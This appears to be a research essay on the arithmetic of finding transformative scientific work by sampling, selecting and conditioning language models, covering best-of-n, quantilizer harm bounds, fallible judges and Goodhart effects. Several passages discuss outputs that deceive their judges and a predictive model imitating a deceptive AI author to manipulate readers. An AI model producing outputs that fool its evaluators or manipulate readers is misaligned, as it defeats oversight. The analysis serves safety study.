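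The Olympiad results are better evidence that ability keeps mattering at the top, because the score came before the career. Although every participant was among the best young mathematicians in their country, each additional point, out of a possible 42, was associated with 2.6% more papers and 4.5% more citations later. At that rate, a 20-point lead would correspond to about 1.7 times as many papers and 2.4 times as many citations. Gold medallists were also about 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as PhD graduates of the ten best mathematics departments. The benefits of ability grow steadily across this group without levelling off, and there is no sign that the top scorers form a separate class.

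Repeated success is the best argument for a separate class. Suppose again that 1 researcher in 10,000 is able enough, and that each of them has a 1 in 30 chance of one transformation. Only 1 able person in 27,000 would then achieve three independent transformations, and a population of 30 million researchers has only 3,000 able people, so probably none of them would. Einstein did fundamental work on light quanta, special relativity and general relativity, which suggests that his chances were much better than 1 in 30 each time. The three weren't fully independent, since general relativity grew out of special relativity and his early fame helped his later work get attention. Mendel and Wegener, who proposed that the continents move, each had only one such success, as one would expect if many people had the ability and few had the luck.

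## The arithmetic of selection

Selection works on finished outputs, so it doesn't matter whether ability or luck made an output great. The relevant rarity is therefore that of transformative achievement, 1 in 300,000, even if the ability behind it is more common.

Suppose that each of a model's outputs is as good as the life's work of a researcher picked at random from the 30 million, and that the outputs are independent. Real models won't behave exactly like this, but much of the arithmetic still applies with a different value of p.

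### The number of draws

One output falls short with probability 1 − p, so n outputs all fall short with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one reaches the level is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calls this chance the coverage. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. A 95% chance of at least one success therefore takes about 3/p draws, or 900,000 in the central case. With 300,000 draws, there is one success on average, but the chance of at least one is only 63%. With the other values of K and N, a 95% chance takes between 30,000 and 30 million draws.

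A perfect judge would recognize the success as soon as it appeared, but a person reading ten manuscripts a day would need almost 250 years to read 900,000.

Coverage grows more slowly if some problems are much harder than others. Iyengar cites a small language model that solves mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems were all equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them. With the model's actual success rates, ten tries would solve 61%, because the model almost never solves some of the problems. Research may be similar. If only one field in three is ripe for transformation, an average rarity of 1 in 300,000 could mean 1 in 100,000 in the ripe fields and no chance in the others. Someone who used every draw on a single field, without knowing which were ripe, would have at most a one-in-three chance of success.

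### How far selection moves the distribution

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far selection has moved a model from its base distribution. It is calculated by taking the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made each output, then averaging over outputs drawn from the selected distribution. If selection made every output it kept 1,024 times more likely, the divergence would be log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

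For best-of-n, the divergence is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive it, we give every output a position u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best) in the base distribution. The winner of n draws is below u only if all n draws are, which has probability uⁿ. The winner's position therefore has density nuⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draw, and the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over winners gives the formula. The first term is there because n draws can make the best output n times more likely. We subtract the second term, which is close to 1 for large n, because the winner is often less extreme than the best output. In 37% of cases, the best of n draws isn't in the top 1/n.

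With 900,000 draws, the formula gives 12.7 nats, or 18.3 bits after dividing by ln 2, which is almost the same as the central case's 18.2 bits.

Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most double the probability of the good one, so the divergence never exceeds 1 bit, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. Similarly, when a judge only passes or fails outputs, selection can make successes at most 1/p times as likely. In the central case, the divergence is 17.0 bits at 900,000 draws and levels off at 18.2 bits.

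The formula is nearly exact if the judge ranks outputs without ties and the same output is very unlikely to appear twice, which is a safe assumption for whole manuscripts.

The 17.0 bits are also the minimum for any method that succeeds 95% of the time, including training. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit of this kind for training a model on solutions it found only once in N attempts. Teaching the model to succeed with probability η requires a divergence of roughly η ln N − H(η), where H(η) is at most 1 bit. With N = 300,000 and η = 0.95, this again comes to 17.0 bits. Training can save a user from drawing 900,000 outputs each time, but it has to change the distribution just as much.

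### The quantilizer and its guarantee

Divergence is an average, so it can hide a huge change in the probability of a few outputs. Taylor's quantilizer limits the change for each output separately. Let γ(a) be the probability of output a in the base distribution, and let a judge rank all the outputs. The quantilizer then produces a with probability

Q(a) = γ(a)/q if a is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise.

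An output that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability. With q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer that always takes the highest-scoring output. One way to build it is to draw from the base distribution until an output lands in the top fraction q, which takes 1/q draws on average.

With a perfect judge, every output is at the level of a transformative scientist when q = p, and one in ten is when q = 10p, or 1 in 30,000. Setting q = 10p is useful if someone can test ten candidates with little effort before acting on any of them.

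Taylor's bound on the expected harm takes one line to prove. Let c(a) be the harm that output a would do, which can be zero but not negative. Since Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/q,

expected harm = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The sum on the right is the expected harm of the base distribution. Selection therefore multiplies the expected harm by at most 1/q, even if nobody knows which outputs are harmful or the judge ranks them badly. According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's work, no other strategy with the same guarantee does better. Any such strategy can make an output at most 1/q times as likely, and the quantilizer already reaches that limit for all the highest-ranked outputs.

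Best-of-n has a similar limit. An output can win only if it is among the n draws, so selection makes it at most n times more likely. The bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) give the same factor in the limiting case that considers only the output whose probability rises the most. With 900,000 draws, this limit is three times looser than a quantilizer's at q = p, and there is still a 5% chance that no draw reaches the target level.

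In the central case, the quantilizer's factor is 300,000. To keep the bound on the chance of a catastrophe below 1%, the base distribution must produce a catastrophe in fewer than 1 in 30 million draws. The base distribution is a population of 30 million researchers, so on average fewer than one of them would have caused a catastrophe.

Testing whether a model meets this requirement would be harder than finding the discovery. By the same 3/p rule, it would take about 90 million draws without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 30 million, which is 100 times as many draws as the search needs.

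*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) identifies another weakness. It splits an output's true value into a part the judge scores and a hidden part, and assumes the hidden part is acceptable on average in the base distribution. Under this assumption, a quantilizer's guarantee about total value holds only if there is a limit to how good the hidden part can be.

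Suppose that one output in a million does a million units of unscored good and another does a million units of unscored harm. The average is zero, so the base distribution looks harmless. If only the harmful output ranks in the top 1/300,000 of outputs, the quantilizer loses 300,000 units on average, while imitation breaks even. The bound on harm alone still holds, but we can no longer use it to judge whether the net result is acceptable. Scientific work could well be like this, because a basic discovery can do a great deal of good or harm.

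Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and a system that maximized the score leaned over and fell. The quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01. That setting is far less selective than the central case of q = 1/300,000. The hopping task had 3,835 human demonstrations, so the best hundredth contained 38 of them, while q = 1/300,000 would have left none.

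### A judge that passes false successes

Now suppose the judge makes mistakes. It passes 90% of true successes and only 0.1% of everything else, which would be an outstanding record for a journal referee. Among 300 million outputs there are about 1,000 successes, and the judge passes 900 of them. It also passes about 300,000 of the others, so only 0.3% of the outputs it passes are true successes.

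If the judge passes a fraction t of true successes and a fraction f of the rest, the real share of what it passes is

tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

For this to be one half, the judge's false-positive rate f has to be about tp, or 1 in 333,000, which is about as low as the frequency of what the judge is looking for.

Drawing more outputs doesn't make one that passes the judge more likely to be a real success. Iyengar shows that if one picks at random among the outputs that pass, the chance of picking a real success is the share of passing outputs that are real multiplied by the chance that at least one output passes. About one output in 1,000 passes here, so 3,000 draws give a 95% chance of having a candidate. The chance that the candidate is real stays at 0.3%, even after 900,000 draws.

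*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the same argument for computer programs that have to pass a set of tests. It treats wrongly rejected successes as a smaller problem, since one can draw more samples. A judge that rejected nine out of ten true successes but never passed a false one would raise the number of draws only tenfold, to 9 million. The paper treats a proof checker as a judge without false positives, but even a proof checker can't tell whether a correct theorem will transform mathematics.

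A shortlist can still be valuable when only 0.3% of its candidates are true successes. The judge passes true successes 900 times as often as other outputs, which supplies 9.8 of the 18.2 bits. The remaining 8.4 bits have to come from checking about 330 candidates for every true success. If each check took a week, this would take a little over six years of work, a small effort for a transformation of physics. The shortlist would be useless if each check needed a new particle accelerator. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of draws can be zero if acting on a false positive does enough harm.

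A second judge with the same error rates would raise the real share to 73% if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. In practice, an output that fools one judge often fools another. Iyengar shows that taking a majority vote over more opinions lowers the real share whenever it increases false passes by a larger factor than true ones. For example, suppose each true success has a 90% chance of passing each vote, and all the false passes come from a few deceptive outputs that each have a 60% chance of passing. With enough votes, both kinds almost always pass. True passes rise by a factor of 1.1 and false ones by 1.7, so the real share falls from 0.3% to 0.2%.

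An output that passes only after many failures also deserves more suspicion than one that passes immediately, because a larger share of passing answers are false when a model rarely solves the problem. When Rao and colleagues had people check mathematics answers that had passed an automatic check, 28% were false on problems that took two attempts and 49% on problems that took five to eight. Estimates from two AI judges were at most half as high. A success found after 300,000 attempts would need much stronger evidence than either kind of check provides.

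### A judge that gives noisy scores

Many judges score outputs, but never with perfect accuracy. If quality and the judge's errors both follow normal curves, an output's expected quality is its score multiplied by the correlation between score and quality. Score and quality are both measured in standard deviations above the average. With a correlation of 0.8, an output needs a score of 5.6 for its expected quality to be 4.5, the level of the central case. Only about 1 output in 100 million scores that high.

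| Correlation between score and quality | Score needed | How rare the score is |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.5 | 1 in 300,000 (18.2 bits) |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 1 in 3.5 million (21.7 bits) |
| 0.8 | 5.6 | 1 in 100 million (26.6 bits) |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 1 in 9 quintillion (63 bits) |

A correlation of 0.8 between scores and true quality would be excellent for a judge of scientific work, yet it would require more than 300 times as many draws as a perfect judge would. If we still selected the top 1 in 300,000 scores, the selected outputs would average only 3.8 standard deviations above the mean in quality, or about 1 in 12,000. Extreme scores reflect both high quality and lucky errors, and the correlation determines how much of each to expect.

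These cases are mild because large errors are very rare under a normal curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when large errors are more common. They wrote the score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is an independent error, and kept only outputs that scored above a threshold. If errors have a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the remaining outputs grows without limit as the threshold rises. But if errors have a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, expected quality eventually falls back to the average of the base distribution, the same as with no selection.

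Suppose that quality follows a normal curve and that the judge scores 999 outputs in 1,000 exactly right. It overrates the remaining one by at least a point, and by more than x points with probability 1/x². Among outputs that score above 3, almost nine in ten have the correct score. Among those above 5, only about 1 in 160 does. Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 makes overrated outputs about 4.5 times rarer and correctly scored ones more than 10 quadrillion times rarer. The top 300,000th of scores starts at about 17, where practically every output is overrated. This judge would be very useful for finding the best 1 in 1,000, but worse than useless for finding an Einstein, because people would trust its choices.

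A limit on the divergence doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model produces a certain output once in a trillion draws, and training raises that to once in a thousand. The output is now a billion times more likely, but the divergence is only about 0.03 bits, because the other 999 draws in a thousand come from almost the same distribution as before. If the judge overrates that output enough, the average score can rise enormously while quality stays the same. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, some models reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence. A quantilizer avoids this failure because it limits how much more likely any single output can become.

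It isn't clear how often judges of research make heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two small reward models, AI systems trained to score text as people would. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, both on random text and on 16,000 responses from a chat model, and a deliberate search for text with very high scores found only modest scores. However, their largest sample had 30,000 texts, too few to reveal an error that occurs once in 300,000. They also acknowledge that quality and error don't seem to be independent in practice.

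Quality itself may be heavy-tailed too, as eminence scores are. Real breakthroughs could then keep up with the judge's mistakes at the top.

In *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) analyse a version of best-of-n that picks one of the n outputs at random, with better odds for those that score higher. They find that it can do better than always taking the top score when the judge is unreliable. But it is much less able to find very rare outputs. If scores run evenly from 0 to 1, a transformative output in the central case scores above 0.999996. When the parameter that controls how strongly scores affect the odds is set to 100, such an output is only about 10% more likely to be picked than one at 0.999, which is only in the top thousandth.

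### Splitting the task into steps

This all assumes the judge sees only the finished work. Suppose a discovery takes six steps and a random researcher gets each one right 1 time in 10. The chance of getting all six right in one go is 1 in a million, so it takes a million draws on average. If the judge can check each step before the next one begins, each step can be repeated until it succeeds, which takes an average of ten draws per step, or 60 in total.

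By the same arithmetic, reaching the top fifth on all eight of Shockley's hurdles takes 40 draws on average if each hurdle is drawn and checked separately, instead of 390,625 if a single draw must succeed on all eight.

Splitting the task also makes imperfect judges much more useful. Suppose the judge that passes 90% of true successes and 0.1% of the rest checks only the finished six-step discovery. Only 1 in a million outputs is a true success, so false positives far outnumber real discoveries, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the outputs it passes are real. If it instead checks each step, where 1 in 10 attempts succeeds, 99% of what it passes at each stage is correct, and the finished work is correct 94% of the time.

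The hard part of step-by-step selection is finding steps that someone can check separately. In 1912 and 1913 Einstein considered equations for gravity very close to the ones he published in 1915, but rejected them because he thought they conflicted with established physics. If the best available judge of a step can make that mistake, selecting step by step will sometimes discard the right path, and it may also keep a wrong one that looks better at first.

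Selecting at each step reduces the number of draws to 60, but it doesn't improve the safety bound. Picking from the best tenth at each of six steps can make a particular sequence 10⁶ times more likely, the same factor as selecting the best millionth of finished outputs. Suppose a dangerous procedure needs six ingredients, each harmless alone, and 1 researcher in 30 would choose the relevant ingredient at each step. About 1 random sequence in 729 million would contain all six. If the judge happens to favour those ingredients, the chance of each can rise tenfold to 1 in 3, and the chance of all six to 1 in 729, a millionfold increase.

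This is one reason quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated choices, a problem MIRI's summary mentions. The bound is much better if the harm from each step is separate and adds up. The expected harm of each step then rises by at most a factor of ten, and so does the total. But that assumption rules out plans in which harmless steps combine into something dangerous.

### Whether the bound is too pessimistic

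The factor of 1/q is a worst case, reached only if all the harmful outputs rank in the top fraction q. In general, selection multiplies expected harm by the share of the harm that comes from that top fraction, divided by q. If harm were unrelated to rank, the top 1 in 300,000 outputs would account for 1/300,000 of the harm, and selection would add no danger. If those outputs accounted for 1% of the harm, the factor would be 3,000, and a catastrophe rate of 1 in 300,000 in the base distribution would be low enough to keep the risk at 1%.

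This is a good reason not to read the bound as a forecast. However, harm and rank are probably related in some fields. A brilliant paper on how viruses spread could also be a guide to making a more dangerous virus. An output that misleads its judge would also tend to rank highly. The bound is useful because it holds however strong these effects are, while a more optimistic figure would require estimating them.

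Another reply is that q can be smaller if we know more about the judge. The proof that bounds harm also bounds the size of the judge's errors. If the average error is ε in the base distribution, it is at most ε/q among the selected outputs, so a judge ten times more accurate allows a q ten times smaller. This helps a lot for some tasks, such as those where the judge is a proof checker and even extreme selection should leave the accepted proofs valid.

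For judging whole scientific contributions, the requirement is much harder to meet. With q = 1/300,000 and scores from 0 to 1, keeping the average error among selected outputs below 0.1 requires an average error below 1 in 3 million in the base distribution. If every error were a complete misjudgement, confirming that would take about 9 million test cases with no errors. A more accurate judge would still miss harms that its scores leave out, so the catastrophe rate would still have to be low.

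A model that starts closer to the target also needs less selection. If conditioning could raise the share of transformative outputs to 1 in 100, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 would be enough, and it would multiply expected harm by at most 100. But that bound is relative to the conditioned distribution, which could have a higher catastrophe rate than the original.

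## What a model trained on human text contains, and how far conditioning moves it

So far, the base distribution has given each of 30 million researchers an equal chance of being drawn. But a language model learns from text, so authors count in proportion to how much they wrote and how often others copied it.

### Counting words instead of people

If the 100 transformative scientists wrote a million words each, and all research text comes to a trillion words, their share of the text is 1 in 10,000, or 13.3 bits instead of 18.2. The difference comes entirely from assuming that they write 30 times as much as the average researcher, since a trillion words spread over 30 million researchers is about 33,000 words each. Copying can raise their share further. If the training data contain ten copies of everything they wrote and one copy of everything else, their share is about 1 in 1,000, or 10 bits.

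These figures are too favorable to the model, because most of those words don't describe the discoveries. Darwin wrote several volumes on barnacles, and Newton wrote at length about alchemy and biblical prophecy. If only 10,000 of each author's million words set out the discovery, the discoveries make up 1 in a million words of the text, or 19.9 bits. They are then rarer in the text than their authors are among researchers. Ten copies of each discovery's account would bring the figure back to 16.6 bits.

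Even those 10,000 words mostly report a finished result and leave out the failed attempts. A model can learn from Einstein's papers of November 1915 how to present a theory of gravity, but they contain few examples of how to find one. Later textbooks repeat the theory so often that any modern model can explain it, but explaining it adds nothing to physics.

The training data also contain much more than research. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) assembled 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from 1700 to 1913 for *A Language Model from 1913*. Papers from the Royal Society make up 70 million of them, or 0.13%, while books of all kinds make up over 99%. A prompt laid out like a scientific paper already rules out most novels and sermons, so this imbalance matters less than it seems to.

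Who got to write matters more. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* cites psychologists who warn that surviving historical texts come mostly from elites. In science, those texts leave out many of the assistants and instrument makers, whose know-how nobody wrote down. Training can also make rare outputs rarer than they are in the data, so a model may produce exceptional work less often than it appears in the training text.

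### Facts that appear only once

Copying makes a model more likely to imitate a great scientist but may do little to help it find anything new. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) links discovery to "monofacts", facts that appear exactly once in the data.

The idea comes from a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies and 50 of them are the only one of their species in the catch, there is roughly a 5% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species not yet caught. Similarly, if 20% of the statements in a training set appear only once, about 20% of further statements drawn from the same source will be new. A well-calibrated model (one whose probabilities match real frequencies) should therefore assign about 20% of its probability to statements it was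 never trained on.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had used this reasoning to explain why language models make things up. They assumed that every unseen statement was equally likely to be true and that false statements vastly outnumbered true ones, so almost everything new would be false. Uzunoglu and colleagues add a frontier of plausible conjectures, each with a probability of being true between α and β. The expected share of a model's outputs that are discoveries is then at most

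β × (monofact rate + calibration error + sampling error).

With a monofact rate of 20%, a β of 1 in 1,000 and negligible errors, at most 1 output in 5,000 is a discovery, and each discovery comes with at least 999 false conjectures from the frontier. If half of the frontier's conjectures were true, there would be one false conjecture for each discovery, but conjectures that safe are unlikely to transform a field.

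There is also a lower bound, which depends on how much of the model's new output is on the frontier. If a share ρ of the new output consists of arbitrary falsehoods, the lower bound is roughly α(1 − ρ) times the monofact rate. If all of the new output is arbitrary falsehoods, ρ is 1 and no discoveries are guaranteed, however many monofacts the model learned from.

To test the theory, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models on data sets with different monofact rates. In one task the models proposed chemical formulas for materials with specified properties, and in the other they proposed changes to DNA that would produce a specified pattern of gene regulation. An answer counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result published after the models' training data ended. Higher monofact rates led to more discoveries in two families of models, and greater diversity in the training data could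 not explain this. The effect weakened when repeated training on the same data made the models worse calibrated.

On this account, another reprint of *On the Origin of Species* makes Darwin's style more probable but adds no monofacts, while an obscure paper on an unusual beetle may add several. Much of the scientific literature is obscure, which is encouraging for models trained on all of it. However, the new entries sought in the tests were of a familiar kind, which Kuhn would have called normal science, and the bounds apply to the number of new truths, not their importance.

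### How a prompt changes the output

Conditioning a model on a prompt changes the probabilities it gives to different kinds of author, and the text it produces then changes to match what it has learned about those authors. A model doesn't necessarily represent authors separately, but to predict text well it has to behave roughly as if it did.

The first step follows Bayes' rule:

odds after the prompt = odds before × (how often such authors write this ÷ how often others do).

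Suppose that 1 word in 10,000 comes from transformative scientists, and that the prompt is a passage 1,000 times as common in their work as in other people's. The odds that the passage comes from one of them rise from 1:9,999 to 1,000:9,999, or a probability of about 9%. The prompt supplies about 10 bits without anyone sampling or judging outputs.

Finding such a passage is difficult. An announcement that the paper overturns the foundations of physics would help only a little, because amateurs write that too, and Einstein called his first paper on relativity "On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies". If 1 in 20 transformative papers announced a revolution and 1 in 200 of the others did, the announcement would raise the odds that a paper is transformative by a factor of only 10, or 3.3 bits. Putting Einstein's name in the prompt has a similar weakness, since other people wrote most of the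 text that contains it.

The second step can fail even if the first works perfectly. A million words by one author contain tens of thousands of examples of the author's vocabulary and tone, but perhaps a hundred choices of research problem. The evidence that a choice was good may appear only decades later, in text by somebody else. A model will therefore learn how great scientists write much more easily than how they choose what to work on.

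Labels added during training can make the distinction clearer. If every chess game in the data begins with the players' ratings, a model can learn which moves go with a rating of 1,200 and which with 2,000, and a user can then ask for play at 2,000. But if no player in the data is rated above 2,000, the games don't determine what a request for 3,500 should produce. The model might continue the trend, play at 2,000 or treat the number as an error. Scientific papers have no rating, and the obvious substitutes, such as citation counts, measure something else. The most-cited paper of the twentieth century, for example, describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a solution.

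Attempts to make models write like people of the past give some idea of how far a prompt can move a model. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *Chronologic* (2026) compares Talkie with modern models on tasks that involve representing the past. Kimi K3, a much larger modern model, scored 94.4 for knowledge, while the conversational version of Talkie scored 22.6. Kimi also matched the right date more closely, with an error of 6.6 years compared with 12.6. But it scored 24.0 for human authenticity, below Talkie's 32.1.

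A modern model can get the facts and the date right and still produce less authentic text than a far weaker model trained on text from the period. When *Chronologic* measured the probabilities models assigned to possible answers, some modern models did worse than random guessing on fill-in-the-blank questions because they assigned a higher probability to modern wording than to authentic wording. Further training on period text considerably improved one small modern model. Historical style should be an easy target for conditioning, since it shows in every sentence and the data include millions of examples, whereas scientific originality has far fewer examples and is much harder to see in text.

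### How a model can outplay its teachers

A model can also do better than the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on chess games and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in the data. They trace this to sampling at a low temperature, which favours the model's most probable outputs. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

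If players in some position find the best move 40% of the time and make each of six different mistakes 10% of the time, a model sampling at a temperature of 1 copies these frequencies and is wrong 60% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the frequencies, giving 0.16 for the best move and 0.01 for each mistake. When these are rescaled to sum to 1, the model finds the best move 73% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, that rate approaches 100%, although no player in the data is that reliable.

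This works because the players make different mistakes. If 60% of them made the same mistake and 40% found the best move, a temperature of 0.5 would lower the model's success rate from 40% to 31%, and a temperature near zero would lower it to about zero.

Transformative ideas usually start in a worse position than that. If 999 texts in 1,000 support the accepted theory and one supports its eventual replacement, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the replacement's probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in a million, which is 20 bits instead of 10. Raising the temperature to 2 would make it about 1 in 33, but would do the same for any equally rare mistake. A low temperature lets a model outplay a crowd of club players, but would make it less likely to propose a theory like Copernicus's, because it favors what most of a community agrees on.

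Some discoveries may require only combining what experts in different fields already know. If one group of chemists knows half of an answer and another group knows the other half, a model that is reliable in both fields might put the halves together even if no single chemist could. But this works only if each half is the usual view in its own field.

### Asking for more than any human has done

Conditioning may become dangerous if the request is too ambitious. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a good predictive model has to find the most likely circumstances in which a piece of text would exist. If the text is very improbable in the ordinary world, those circumstances may be strange.

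Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in a billion to a paper by a human more capable than any so far, and 1 in 10 million to a paper by an equally capable AI. If a prompt fits both equally well, the AI is still 100 times as likely as the human to be the source. The source could also be a novel, which can say that its hero has solved quantum gravity without containing the solution. A model that continues the novel will write something that sounds right to a reader.

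If an AI author is deceptive, the model will be predicting text meant to manipulate its readers. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to be more of a risk in text from the future, when more powerful AI systems probably exist. Dating a prompt to 2060 to get more advanced physics may therefore also make a deceptive author more likely. The researchers add that such prompts are safe only if misaligned AI was already unlikely in that future, so relying on them may not reduce the overall risk.

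One reply is that searching for an Einstein doesn't require going beyond the range of human ability. About 100 such people have existed in the central case, so a prompt that describes a gifted physicist in an ordinary department should still make a human the most likely author. A user could also ask for several modest steps instead of a complete scientific revolution, and date each step in the present or the past.

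Conditioning works better for specifying the author than for specifying the result. No human has yet written a correct and complete theory of quantum gravity, so a prompt that assumes one exists is improbable no matter which author it names. Asking for promising first steps avoids this problem, but then someone has to judge which steps are promising. Dating the prompt to the present also does less to keep the model from predicting AI-written text than it did in 2023, because physicists now write papers with AI systems.

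### Excellent students

Thomas Wolf raises a different objection in *The Einstein AI model*. Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, was responding to a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would compress a century of discoveries into five to ten years. Wolf had been a straight-A student who could predict exam questions, and was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher. He thinks breakthroughs come from questioning what one has learned, so it is a mistake to see Newton or Einstein as scaled-up good students. In his view, language models mostly fill the gaps between things humans already know.

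If Wolf is right, conditioning a model to be more able could move it in the wrong direction. Going from average students to excellent ones would make the model better at answering other people's questions, but no number of bits in that direction would produce an Einstein.

Fortune (2025) reported a later version of his argument, in which he said that discovery, like art, calls for the most interesting output rather than the most likely. The writer Adam Mastroianni makes a similar point with a story about an AI in ancient Greece that has learned everything people know. When asked how to land on the moon, it replies that this is impossible because the moon is a god.

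Wolf's standard for a breakthrough is lower than it sounds. He estimates that breakthroughs happen once or twice a year, which would make 125 to 250 since 1900. The central case has only 50 transformative scientists in that period, so his standard is closer to the generous K of 1,000. His examples include the realization that CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, could be used to edit genes.

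Recent physics tests fit his description of excellent students. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere re-examined 250 model answers that graders had marked wrong on physics benchmarks, and found only 12 genuine physics errors. John Sous of Yale expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard, but says it isn't clear whether it can handle confusing phenomena that nobody has a model for yet. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* reports that the only one of the 50 unpublished problems GPT-6 Astra failed required working out a differential equation from a given curve. That resembles inferring a law from observations on a small scale, though the question was also ambiguous and no other model solved it.

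The physicist Suvrat Raju calls the models' weakness at choosing problems a lack of scientific taste, according to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*. The same article describes a researcher who let ChatGPT and Claude choose a topic in high-energy physics and write a draft paper together. The models finished within hours, but people needed weeks to check the draft.

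Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes Wolf's objection more precise in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) by distinguishing three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out the consequences of a rule, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for something puzzling. He thinks language models have mastered induction and are close to mastering deduction. He thinks they can also manage simple abduction, such as choosing the disease that best explains a patient's symptoms, but cannot invent a cause that nobody has described before.

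Zahavy's main example is general relativity. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he argues that Einstein had almost no data showing that a new theory was needed. Newton's theory fitted the observations very well except for a tiny shift in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had little to correct, and might also have explained the shift by adding a planet. Zahavy accepts that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions.

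Besides prediction errors, there are contradictions between theories. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, whereas special relativity says that no influence can travel faster than light. A system trained to look for contradictions between accepted theories could have found this one in 1905, without any new observations. Finding it would not have been enough, since other physicists saw it too, but it would have pointed to the right problem.

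An experiment with simulated planets supports Zahavy more directly. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, reports that Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues trained a model on many planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would infer the law of gravity. It learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different law of gravity for each system, and all of them were wrong. A model can evidently make accurate predictions without finding the simple rule behind them.

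In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, a counterexample to the claim that models only fill gaps. According to 张, Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress because the system introduced some small new abstractions instead of finding the answer by brute force, though he added that it still combined ideas from the existing literature. Wolf had predicted that AI would soon produce proofs more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said that this would still be an A student's answer to somebody else's question.

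The case closest to his standard is disputed. On November 25, 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint proposing a new approach to quantum gravity, after working extensively with GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems introduced by the AI, and that the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called it a publicity stunt. Even if the theory survives scrutiny, the case would not fully meet the standard, because a human chose the problem.

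Wolf's objection is strongest against conditioning a model to be cleverer. It is weaker as a claim about what text contains, because the literature includes dissent. Copernicus contradicted nearly every astronomer of his time, but he knew that Aristarchus had proposed a sun-centred system in antiquity. A model trained on the same books would have given that idea a small probability. Raising that probability without also raising the probability of every other rejected idea would have required a reason to prefer it, which Copernicus supplied. Wolf sees the problem as one of incentives and thinks models might produce revolutions if developers found a way to reward them for questioning their training.

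### Models that have never read about relativity

The most direct test is whether a model can make a discovery that is absent from its training data. Ordinary models are unsuitable because their training data covers nearly all known discoveries. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to behave as if its training data ended earlier doesn't reliably exclude later information, especially when that information is only causally related to the question.

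Disguising the discovery doesn't work reliably either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test on three historical episodes and two artificial ones, in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two explanations was a reinterpretation, such as Einstein's relativity rather than Lorentz's aether theory. The model was right in 87% of trials when the episodes kept their names, but only 48% when neutral labels replaced them, where guessing would give 50%. It still got relativity right every time, because the formula is recognizable whatever its symbols are called. Without relativity, it was right in only 17 of the 48 disguised trials.

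Several teams have therefore trained models only on old text. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, used data from before 1900 and tried to get his model to arrive at quantum theory and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. He described to it phenomena that physicists of the time could observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but it couldn't develop the suggestion. Most of its attempts failed, and it usually just imitated how historical texts discuss physics.

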